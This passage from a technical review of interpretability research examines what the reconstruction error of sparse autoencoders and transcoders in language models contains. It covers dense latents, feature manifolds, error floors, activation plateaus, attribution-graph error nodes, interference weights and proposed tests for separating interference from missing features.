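The linear map recovers more of the interference when the interference lies in directions where little else varies. If interference makes up 5% of the variance in every direction, the map recovers 5% of it, and the other 95% ends up in the nonlinear part of the error. If the interference lies in directions where it has nine times the variance of everything else, the map recovers 90%. In the synthetic test, the added noise probably lay mostly in directions where the artificial activations vary little, but real interference may not. Neither part of the error can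 therefore serve as a measure of interference, whatever its share of the total.

### Dense latents

The dense remainder need not be noise either. Most SAEs contain latents that activate on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training didn't reduce their number either. The dense latents evidently come from something in the activations.

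Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent can only be positive, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. They then sorted dense latents by what they track:

- Some follow the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text.
- In middle layers, some stay active over long passages and seem to mark whichever topic is current. Steering the model along such a pair of latents moved its continuations towards one of the two topics in that text, but the effect was mostly unrecognisable to a judge who had seen only other texts.
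- Near the output, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.
- Others lie in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of them changed how spread out the model's predictions were, largely through the rescaling step before the output.

Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any category. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that even the meaningful ones may span the right space without aligning with the directions the model uses.

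These results show that language models carry information that is almost always present, which supports Gao and colleagues' guess that activations contain more than sparse features. They also show that an SAE can represent such information if it occupies few dimensions, in which case it uses up active latents instead of adding to the reconstruction error. At the layer that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE has about a hundred dense latents (the 21 dense letter latents are a fifth of them), so at least ten of the latents active on an average token are dense. Only dense content spread over many more dimensions than the L0 allows has to stay in the error. Computational interference is one candidate for such content, but Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because they studied only what the SAE had captured.

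### Curved families of features

Some language models represent the days of the week as directions on a circle. Such a curved family of related directions is called a feature manifold. Extra latents can tile a manifold ever more finely, so reconstruction error could fall more slowly as the dictionary grows.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing latents among features. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and causes a loss $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, the best SAE with $N$ latents minimises

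$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

Suppose the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every feature is a single direction that needs one latent, the SAE learns the $N$ most common features, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If instead every feature is a manifold on which the loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, the outcome depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger.

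When $\alpha < \beta$, extra latents mostly go to new features. When $\beta < \alpha$, they mostly go to common manifolds, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, ten times as many latents find five times as many features. The loss then falls as $N^{-0.05}$, and halving it takes about a million times as many latents. In practice the loss has a floor, even though all of the error comes from structure that the model may well use. In one simulation with a single manifold, which was the most common feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

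Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real SAEs behave like this, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. They trained small SAEs on artificial manifolds. When the data points lay on the surface of a sphere, extra latents kept lowering the loss slowly, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which is more realistic because features vary in strength, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned a set of axes, each with a positive and a negative latent. A manifold of this sort uses up active latents, much like the dense content above.

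Estimating $\alpha$ is harder. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequencies of the latents, sorted from common to rare, fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. Michaud and colleagues infer an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, but by their definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. Neither estimate is reliable, because latent frequencies are a rough guide to feature frequencies.

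If many latents tiled one manifold, their directions would be almost parallel. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that few latents had a very close neighbour. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had one, and many of these latents were active on single digits or letters. In the SAE they examined further, none of the close neighbours activated in 250 million tokens. In an image model, a larger fraction of latents had close neighbours, but these may simply be duplicates.

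### Whether the floor has held

Gao and colleagues fitted their error floor at a single layer of a model that outsiders can't examine. In May 2026, Zaher and colleagues extended the analysis to all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, covering 68 layers. Most of these layers have SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a floor, but three layers in each model have up to seven widths, the largest with about a million latents. The fits gave a nonzero floor at all six of these layers.

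Fits with a constant floor were also competitive with three alternative formulas at every one of the six layers and had the best score at five. The floor takes up much of the error. In the three layers of the 2B model, the part of the error above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.38 to 0.40. A fit without a floor gives exponents between 0.12 and 0.23, because the floor flattens the curve. Working backwards from these numbers, the floor would be a little under half of the error at 65,000 latents in the layer with the steepest curve, and about three quarters in the layer with the flattest. (Zaher and colleagues measure error relative to the squared length of each activation, not the variance, so their floors are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues'.)

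#### Curvature as an explanation

Zaher and colleagues attribute the floor to geometry, treating a layer's activations as points on one curved surface. Close to any point, a surface with $d$ dimensions is nearly flat, and $d$ directions are enough to describe it. Further away it bends, and describing the bend takes up to $d(d+1)/2$ more directions. At the six layers, $d$ is about 15 to 26, so a full local description could need between 135 and 377 directions, far more than an L0 of 50 allows.

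To test this, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, choosing each surface's dimension (4 to 16) and curvature separately. All of the SAEs had 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because 32 active latents can easily describe a flat surface of at most 16 dimensions.

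In the language models, the layers with more dimensions and more curvature also had higher floors. With only three layers compared per model, each model had a one in six chance of matching this order by luck, and Zaher and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Curvature also predicted the exponents of fits without a floor very well across all 68 layers, including held-out blocks of layers that depth alone failed to predict. Zaher and colleagues think this is largely because curvature tracks the floor.

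This does not prove that curvature causes the floor. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that no sparse combination of latents can reconstruct the bend, even with infinitely many latents. That is true for a fixed set of 50 directions, but an SAE can choose different latents for every activation, and Gao and colleagues observed that a dictionary with latents everywhere can reconstruct anything. Curvature should therefore make the error fall more slowly as the dictionary grows, but not stop it from falling. The conclusion of Zaher and colleagues' paper is more careful than the appendix and leaves open whether the floor would persist at infinite width.

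The paper's measure of curvature would also respond to noise. It measures how much more of the variance lies outside the main local directions among an activation's 200 nearest neighbours than among its 30 nearest. Thirty points span at most 30 dimensions, so 20 main directions capture most of their variance even if they are noise in thousands of dimensions. The same number of directions captures much less of the variance of 200 points. For pure noise, the share outside the main directions rises from about 17% to 45%, so the measure would indicate strong curvature where there is none. This estimate is not in the paper, which takes the curvature of noise to be zero. A layer with more computational interference could therefore appear to have both a higher floor and more curvature. The artificial surfaces contained no noise, so they can't settle whether interference or curvature is at work in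 Gemma.

#### How firm the floor is

The widest Gemma Scope SAEs are also the furthest from convergence, because their training budgets grew more slowly than their widths. Undertraining raises their error, which makes the error curve look flatter than it is. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the SAE with 128,000 latents did worse than the one with 16,000 at an L0 of 50. Zaher and colleagues discarded such points before fitting floors, which removed the worst cases of undertraining but not the milder ones. The discarded points were about 9% of the total at the six layers, mostly at the two largest widths. Gao and colleagues trained close to convergence and still found a floor, so undertraining is unlikely to fully explain the floor.

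The floor has therefore been found in a second family of models, at every layer where anyone could fit it, and with a different type of SAE. In the 9B model it is highest at layer 20, where Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear FVU didn't fall with width. Whether the floor is constant is much less certain. Gemma Scope's widths run from 16,000 to about a million, a factor of 64, and over that range a component that shrinks as slowly as Gao and colleagues' Gaussian noise would lose only about 15% of its size. A decline that small would be hard to distinguish from a constant in a curve with seven points or fewer, the last of them from undertrained SAEs.

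## What happens when the error is removed, replaced or traced through a circuit

Replacing an activation with its dictionary reconstruction removes the error from the network, and the resulting change in performance can be measured. Performance should stay about the same or improve slightly if the error is only interference noise, and should drop if the error contains features missing from the dictionary.

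Noise-cancelling terms make this test hard to interpret. In the earlier example, a transcoder with 20 active latents misses more than 80% of the term that a layer writes to cancel the noise. Swapping it in leaves most of the noise in place and disrupts later layers, even though the deleted error held no information that the network needed. Harm is therefore compatible with both missing features and pure interference, and only a lack of harm would favour one of them, pure interference.

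The problem mainly affects transcoders and SAEs on a layer's output. An SAE on the residual stream removes the noise itself, so a later layer that corrects for the noise would have little to subtract. Any harm then more likely comes from missing features, dense structure or the SAE's own mistakes, such as wrong latents or activation strengths in the reconstruction.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

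In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested public SAEs for the residual stream (the running total of layer outputs) of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. He replaced activations with their reconstructions on 2 million tokens and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. The gap remained when he corrected the length of the reconstructions. It also remained when he replaced the activation at a single token, so it was not caused by errors building up over the text. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

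But a random point is an odd comparison, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose 50 of the 768 dimensions contain 90% of the variance, and later layers read mostly from those. A random vector has about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, while an error distributed like the activations has 90%, about 14 times as much. That error would do more harm than a random one of the same length, even if it were meaningless.

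Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already used a better kind of random direction, although they did not test SAE errors. They drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones and pushed a real activation towards them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this weakens the features already active, because the direction is the target minus the original activation. Such pushes changed the output more than others of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other, unrelated activations, either both artificial or both real.

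They then reran Gurnee's experiment. The reconstructions still did much more harm than random points. The new baselines were generally closer to the SAE errors, but the match varied considerably by layer. At layer 6, the SAE errors did nearly the same harm as the artificial mixtures, for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The paper's summary concludes that the errors are no longer pathologically large, while its results section says that questions remain about the differences between layers. Most of the gap seems to have come from the baseline, but the results don't show that it vanished at every layer.

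Deleting interference moves an activation closer to its clean signal, while adding unrelated noise moves it further away. If the error is mostly interference, removing it should therefore do clearly less harm than the fairer baseline, a random disturbance of the same size and similar distribution. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, removing the error did about as much harm. This counts against interference being most of the error there, but it doesn't set a limit on interference's share, because harmless interference combined with missing features of more than average importance could do the same total harm. Engels and colleagues also found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each raise a model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, which suggests that neither part is inert.

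Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs have large reconstruction errors that change the predictions little. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along these error directions, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart. An SAE can thus leave out a large part of the activation with little effect on the model's predictions, provided it is trained to preserve those predictions.

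This pattern is expected if activations contain many directions that the network never uses. It doesn't prove interference, because an end-to-end SAE might preserve the predictions by sending information along a different route through the later layers. A variant that also has to reproduce the activations of later layers showed the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. But the discarded part could be real content that matters little for predicting the next token.

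### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for signs of the error correction that Hänni and colleagues had predicted. They rotated a real activation early in GPT-2 Small in random directions and found that the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This region of little change is called an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance, the predictions changed as soon as they began rotating it.

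Plateaus make even a harmless result hard to interpret. If an SAE's error is at right angles to its reconstruction and makes up 20% of the activation's squared length, replacing the activation with the reconstruction rotates it by about 27 degrees. A plateau 40 degrees wide would absorb an error of that size in a random direction, but it might also absorb the loss of a weak but real feature.

Plateaus can be read as error correction. A real activation might have 100 active features out of 20,000, and a random push adds a little to the readings of many features. If the layers filter out small readings, the output doesn't change until the push is large. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that plateaus can arise without superposition. The commenter argued that a network that performs well has to give similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be stable around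 real activations, while training doesn't require it to be stable around artificial ones. Heimersheim agreed that the test can't detect superposition. He replied that the objection explains why a network should be stable but not how, and acknowledged that any mechanism with thresholds might produce that stability.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's in GPT-2 Large. The output changed steadily for some pairs, but for others it stayed near the first text's output, jumped, and then stayed near the second's. Each further layer flattened these plateaus and sharpened the jump between them. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus entirely, while holding the attention outputs constant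 changed little. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without the rescaling step before each layer. The plateaus coincided with stretches where the MLP layers respond weakly to changes in their input, and the jumps with stretches where they respond strongly.

These results place the plateaus in the layers where computation in superposition would take place, but they don't show that the plateaus exist to remove interference. A ReLU is flat below its threshold, so a network with one neuron per feature would also have weakly responding regions. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) finds that the plateaus are much larger than the regions where a fixed set of neurons is active, so the two are not the same.

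Dictionaries don't fully reproduce this stability. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tests activations assembled from SAE latents. Copying the statistical and geometric properties of real latents made them more like real activations, but they still had no plateaus. Whatever stabilises real activations could equally be in the reconstruction error or in combinations of latents that the assembly didn't copy.

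#### How strong the filtering is

The exponent $p$ that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured is more informative about error correction than a plateau, because it compares feature directions with mixtures of them. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a mean $p$ of 2.42 for directions that contrast pairs of inputs, 2.28 for SAE latents and 2.21 for MELBO directions. The controls ranged from 2.03 to 2.05. One control used differences between randomly paired activations, which are constructed like the contrastive directions but have no shared concept, so the result isn't just an effect of how activations are distributed.

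The exponents can be turned into a filtering strength, a calculation that is not in the paper. In their model, a push spread evenly over $N$ equally sensitive features has to be

$$N^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

times as long as a push along a single feature to have the same effect. With $p$ = 2.42 and two features, that is 6% longer. If the formula held for many features at once, a push spread over 20,000 features would have to be about 2.4 times as long. With a perfect threshold for each feature, it would have to be 141 times as long. The measured filtering therefore looks real but weak, much closer to no filtering than to the clean rounding in Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layer. The directions tested are probably imperfect copies of the true features, however, and in the toy model misalignment pulled $p$ towards 2.

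Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that they cannot directly show computation in superposition, only a property that it should require. Their search for directions with a high $p$ also found some that don't otherwise behave like features. The evidence on SAE latents is mixed. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) found that pushes along SAE latents, like random pushes, had to be much larger than contrastive ones to have an effect. This result and the one for $p$ can both hold, because $p$ measures whether a direction stands out from its mixtures, not how sensitive the network is to it.

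### Error nodes in attribution graphs

One can also keep the error and trace its influence rather than delete it. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work does this with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the input of one MLP layer and help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the transcoders replaced its MLP layers, the model picked the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. That is too inaccurate to explain the original model's answer to a given prompt, so for each layer and token, the method adds back the error (the true MLP output minus the transcoders' prediction) as a constant. It also freezes the attention patterns, and the resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

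An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model for one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens and the candidate outputs, and each edge gives one node's contribution to another. The errors are also nodes, but they have only outgoing edges because they are treated as constants, so the graph can't show where an error came from.

A moderate share of error at each step leaves many explanations incomplete. If 20% of the influence on every node comes from error nodes, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the influence traced back five steps avoids them. Researchers who have worked with these graphs note that error nodes often carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

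An error node can have a large influence without representing a missing feature. If one layer writes noise $\eta$ and a later layer writes $-\eta$, the transcoders reconstruct little of either, and the unreconstructed parts appear in the graph as two error nodes. Every later latent that reads in the direction of the noise then receives two large contributions that cancel. Each error node therefore looks important on its own, even though their combined effect is close to zero.

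#### Transcoder errors and linear paths

Transcoders leave about as much error in a layer's output as SAEs do. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were at least on par with SAEs in sparsity and in how closely the model kept its original behavior with them in place. This is a little surprising, because a transcoder has to predict the output without taking it as input. The similarity is weak evidence about interference, since neither method can rebuild a dense vector from a few dozen latents.

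Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported in 2025 that skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, have lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders and latents that are no harder to interpret. The linear path helps when a layer partly copies its input. If the layer outputs $0.3x$ plus three new features, a plain transcoder has to represent every feature in $x$ to reproduce the $0.3x$ term. A skip transcoder reproduces that term with one matrix and needs only three latents for the rest.

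The same path could carry part of a noise-cancelling term, but the improvement isn't evidence of cancellation. A linear path lowers the error whenever the output depends linearly on the input, which also happens when a layer amplifies dense structure or passes along missing features. The path also doesn't make what it carries easier to interpret. It moves a dense vector out of the error and into a matrix multiplication, which is just as hard to break down into a list of components.

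### Removing error nodes from a grammar circuit

In 2025, a small research team examined what error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B when the model has to make a verb agree with its subject. In "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb should be "go" and not "goes". They used Gemma Scope SAEs and an earlier type of circuit graph, sparse feature circuits, whose error nodes also have incoming edges. They scored circuits by

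$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. It is measured with the full model $M$, with only the circuit $C$ intact, and with everything replaced by its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model.

The score is unstable when the model has no clear preference between the two forms, because the denominator is then close to zero. The evaluation therefore included only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right form. This lowered the score of an example circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. That score is an average, as the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

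The team then replaced the error nodes of the running total at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13. They tried to repair the damage by setting selected latents back to their original values:

- Restoring only the latent for "plural subject" at layer 18 did nothing.
- Restoring the 25 most important latents at layer 18 raised the score to about 0.6.
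- Restoring 25 latents in each of layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.
- Restoring just three latents per layer across layers 16 to 21 repaired the damage completely.

The errors therefore act largely through a narrow group of later latents. The errors that mattered most were in layers 11 to 18, and deleting only the errors from layer 18 on had very little effect.

The team's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a feature. The partial results would stay in the error at each layer until enough had accumulated for an SAE to have a latent for the complete feature. They point out that if the SAEs were simply missing features, about a dozen in a row would have to miss something as common as verb agreement. Other possibilities are that the errors contain older, redundant versions of the same features, or that the reconstructions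 differ so much from real activations that later layers fail to compute the latents properly. Team members disagreed about the cross-layer explanation and could not test it further because the crosscoder they tried to train (a dictionary that covers several layers at once) never worked well.

The most informative result about interference comes from replacing an error node with the error from a prompt whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. This pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Interference could also carry this information by accident, because it depends on which features are active. But once later layers rely on that interference, it is part of the computation and no longer an unwanted term. At least for this task, the network uses some of the error. How much is unclear, since the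 information could take up a tiny part of the error's squared length.

#### Searching the error for computed functions

One member of the team tested whether the error contains logical combinations of features, such as the ANDs that Hänni and colleagues' layer computes. The inputs were statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", which varied in who the speaker was, whether they included the word "not", and whether they were true. At layer 19, a linear probe recovered the exclusive-or of any two of these properties better from the SAE error than from the reconstruction.

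That seemed to support the idea, but probes on the error also did better on the simple properties, and even seemed to beat probes on the full activation. The advantage over the full activation disappeared in related tests when the team trained the probes with a more reliable method, and the team calls the results inconclusive. Probing would have been weak evidence anyway, because layers with random weights already make such combinations readable.

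### Interference weights

Superposition also creates false connections between features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) of Anthropic call interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Suppose a dictionary has found the right features in two layers, and we multiply out the network's weights to get how strongly each feature in the first layer connects to each feature in the second. Some of these connections do useful work, but others exist only because the feature directions overlap.

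The first section's example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows how interference differs from reconstruction error. Suppose a layer only passes each feature on. The overlaps of −0.5 then act as connections between different features, and these connections serve no purpose in the network. As before, a ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is active, but when the first feature has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, the false connection cancels the second.

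The output then contains only the first feature, at strength 1.5. An SAE on that output can rebuild it perfectly, so a false connection has corrupted the computation without leaving any reconstruction error. In larger networks, the false signals that pass through the nonlinearity are one source of the unwanted terms $\eta$, which do end up in the error. Interference weights can therefore cause reconstruction error, but dense structure can also cause it without them.

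#### Telling false connections from real ones

Olah and colleagues define an interference weight in two ways. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the connection would have if the features weren't in superposition. The second is based on whether the loss gets worse when the weight is removed. They studied both in small networks, beginning with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time. In two networks trained from different random starting points, the real weights were large and positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the connections from SAE latents to output tokens in their small language model, which suggests that interference weights also occur in real models.

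Ignoring small weights is not enough to remove interference, because some real and false connections in the language model were the same size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a network that approximates a more complicated function, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. They also compared several ways to pick out real weights that need little compute, such as favouring connections that have a large average effect or are often in use. Checking every connection directly is impractical in a large model, because 10 million latents have 100 trillion possible connections.

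Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem, and Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing them. Only a small fraction of the latents are active on a single prompt, so false connections to inactive latents don't appear. Connections between two active latents remain, including any false part. In the example above, the graph would correctly show the first feature suppressing the second on that input, but it would not show that the suppression was an accidental effect of superposition.

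In an appendix, Olah and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of features that never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. These large negative weights do no harm on normal inputs, because the features they connect are never active together. They would matter on unusual inputs that activate both groups, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. They think alignment research can probably set interference weights aside, but they are not fully convinced and say the whole note deserves low confidence.

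## How to tell interference from missing features, and how much error it could explain

Computational interference shares most of its symptoms with the other three sources of error, so several tests together separate the sources better than any one test. The table shows the expected result of each test if a single source caused all of the error. "Proposal" marks a test that nobody appears to have run on a language model.

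| Test | Missing features | Encoder error | Dense or curved structure | Computational interference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the dictionary at a fixed L0 | Error falls | Error stays or rises | Falls slowly (curved) or hardly at all (dense) | Hardly falls, unless latents memorise recurring patterns | Run |
| Raise L0 | Falls a little, since the features are still missing | Falls if the encoder was cutting off real features | Falls steadily | Falls slowly | Run |
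| Train a second dictionary on the error | Low FVU, latents that people can label | Latents that repeat or correct the first dictionary's | Latents that are nearly always active or nearly parallel | High FVU, latents without a clear meaning | Run |
| Use a better encoder | No change | Error falls | Little change | Little change | Run |
| Predict the error linearly from the activation | Works if the features have directions of their own | Works only for shrinkage | Works if the structure has directions of its own | Works if the noise has directions of its own | Run |
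| Predict the error from products of active latents, then check unseen combinations | Works only for missing conjunctions, and not on unseen ones | Works on both | Mostly fails | Works on both | Products run; unseen combinations a proposal |
| Compute the expected interference from the weights | No match | No match | No match | Matches in direction and size | Proposal |
| Remove the error | Harm | Harm | Harm if the network uses the structure | No harm, unless it removes a noise-cancelling term | Run |

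Interference and dense structure look almost the same in most rows. Only the tests that use products and weights distinguish them, and these tests have the least evidence so far.

Raising L0 is the least informative test, because the error should fall whatever its source. For the GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents, Gao and colleagues' fitted formula gives a total FVU of 0.30 with 32 active latents and 0.23 with 128. Raising L0 also changes what the dictionary learns. An SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see no reason to expect it to do better when feature directions overlap.

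A second dictionary has a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the underlying directions. A low FVU on the error therefore shows that the error has sparse structure, but not that the new latents are features of the network.

### Two proposed tests

#### Unseen combinations

Interference follows a rule, because the same neurons produce it for every combination of features. Suppose one neuron reads the features "French", "dog", "recipe" and "poem" with strengths $u_F$, $u_D$, $u_R$ and $u_P$, and that each pair adds an unwanted term in proportion to the product of its two strengths. The training text contains French with dog, recipe with dog, and recipe with poem, and each pair adds a term of size 1. It never contains French with poem. The size of that term still follows from the others:

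$$u_F u_P = \frac{(u_F u_D)(u_R u_P)}{u_R u_D} = 1.$$

A model of the error that learns such strengths should therefore predict the error on French poems without having seen any. It can't predict a learned concept such as "Starbucks" this way, because text about starfish and coffee tables doesn't show what a network represents when "star" and "coffee" occur together.

Encoder error would also pass this test, because overlapping latents compete in the same way whenever they are active together. Researchers can measure encoder error separately by passing an SAE's reconstructions back through the SAE, as Engels and colleagues did in their synthetic test.

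Some real features would also pass this test. English forms plurals by a rule, so a network could compute "plural of X" for a noun it has rarely seen in the plural. A term that carries over to new combinations is therefore only a candidate for interference, and further evidence has to come from how the network uses it.

#### Interference from the weights

An MLP neuron adds up small contributions from every active feature. If a neuron switches on at 1 and three unrelated latents contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it outputs 0.2, although none of the latents would have switched it on alone. To predict $\eta$ for a token, one could list all such neurons, multiply their outputs by their output weights and add the results. One could then compare this prediction with the actual error in the layer's output, using predictions made for other tokens as a control.

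The prediction's accuracy is limited by the quality of the dictionary that supplies the input features. The prediction also doesn't distinguish accidental interference from intended computation, because a neuron that computes an AND also needs two contributions to switch on. A sensible first step would be to try the method on a small trained network whose interference is known.

### Conjunctions can be noise or features

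Two recent dictionary designs use products of latents, and both treat these products as meaningful.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder but add terms for pairs and triples of active latents to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = c + Az + \lambda_2\, B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3\, \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z).$$

Here $z \otimes z$ lists the products of all pairs of latents, and $B$ holds a direction for each pair. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn separately. PolySAE therefore compresses $z$ to a small set of numbers (64 is typical), squares or cubes them, and maps the result back to the activation space. The idea is that "star" and "coffee" can be active together without the text being about Starbucks, and an ordinary SAE needs a separate latent to tell the difference.

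If pairwise interference made up much of the error, these terms should lower it, but they didn't do so consistently. Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs with 64 active latents on four language models, using three sparsity rules for each. The mean squared error was higher than that of ordinary SAEs in seven of the 12 cases, lower in three and the same in two. This is only weak evidence against pairwise interference making up much of the error. In GPT-2 Small, pair terms built from 64 numbers can reach only 64 of the 768 dimensions, so they could remove at most about 8% of any interference spread evenly across those dimensions.

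The products still changed what the latents represent. Classifiers using a single latent scored about 8% better on average. The learned strength of an interaction barely correlated (0.06) with how often its two latents occur together. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well the interaction matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. The other 88% could be noise or concepts that GPT-4o-mini didn't recognise.

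Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. PolySAE's latents worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of them. But the steering vector was the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions, so the test shows that those directions are better and doesn't test the product terms.

#### Feature integration

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that networks encode how features combine as well as the features themselves. On this view, overlapping directions are structure rather than interference. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. With the SAE limited to its 250 strongest latents, the second model lowered the error on held-out data from 0.367 to 0.281 (23%).

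The part of the correction that is linear in the latents made up 95.5% of its size. If this linear part uses the same latents as the decoder, it amounts to moving the decoder's directions. If it uses latents that the limit of 250 had cut off, it amounts to raising L0. Neither requires any interaction between features. The part that uses products of latents made up the other 4.5% of the correction, which is very roughly 1% of the SAE's original error.

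Claflin then trained the SAE and the correction together, which lowered the error by 41% compared with an ordinary SAE. The effect on the model's predictions again came almost entirely from the linear part, which alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%. The products alone reduced it by 8.6%, and both together reduced it by 51.9%.

Claflin's evidence that the products are meaningful comes from changing one component of the correction and measuring how the model's preferences shift between formal and casual words and between emotional and neutral ones. The two dimensions interacted (p = 0.027). This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one component. Claflin picked it from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the experiment's inputs.

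#### What would decide the question

A product term is a feature if something later in the network depends on it, and unwanted otherwise. To test this, one could remove only the product term of "star" and "coffee" from the activation, leaving "star" and "coffee" themselves in place, and see whether "Starbucks" becomes less likely. As a control, one could instead remove another vector of the same size to which the later layers are about equally sensitive.

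Even a clear effect would not show where the term came from, since the network may have learned to rely on interference, as the subject–verb circuit perhaps did. But it makes little practical difference whether one calls such a term a missing feature or a useful by-product.

### Recurrence across models

Real features should appear in any model trained on similar text, but noise might depend on the random initial weights, as the interference weights did in Olah and colleagues' toy networks. One might therefore treat any part of the error that recurs across models as a missing feature.

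*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares the SAE latents of two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and measures interference as the overlap (cosine similarity) between two latents' directions. It found 459,229 pairs with an overlap above 0.4, very different written descriptions, and a similar counterpart in the other model. Two language models then looked for a less obvious link, such as a shared theme or cause, and at least one of them found a plausible link for only 27.7% of the pairs. One recurring pair consists of a latent for places and a latent for data types in programming languages.

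The overlaps affect a model's behaviour. When Gong and colleagues pushed a model's activations along one latent of a pair, its predictions moved towards words associated with the other, and the shift was larger when the latents overlapped more. Some of the effect carried over to larger models using only text. Adding text associated with overlapping latents to a prompt brought number words into the top 30 predictions of Llama 3.1 70B 8.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for random text. The transfer was not clear for several other kinds of target. When presenting the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gong and colleagues concluded that superposition in language models is not random.

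That conclusion fits the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, where the statistics of the text determined which directions overlapped. Models trained on similar text would then share some of their interference, so recurrence across models would not prove that a feature is missing.

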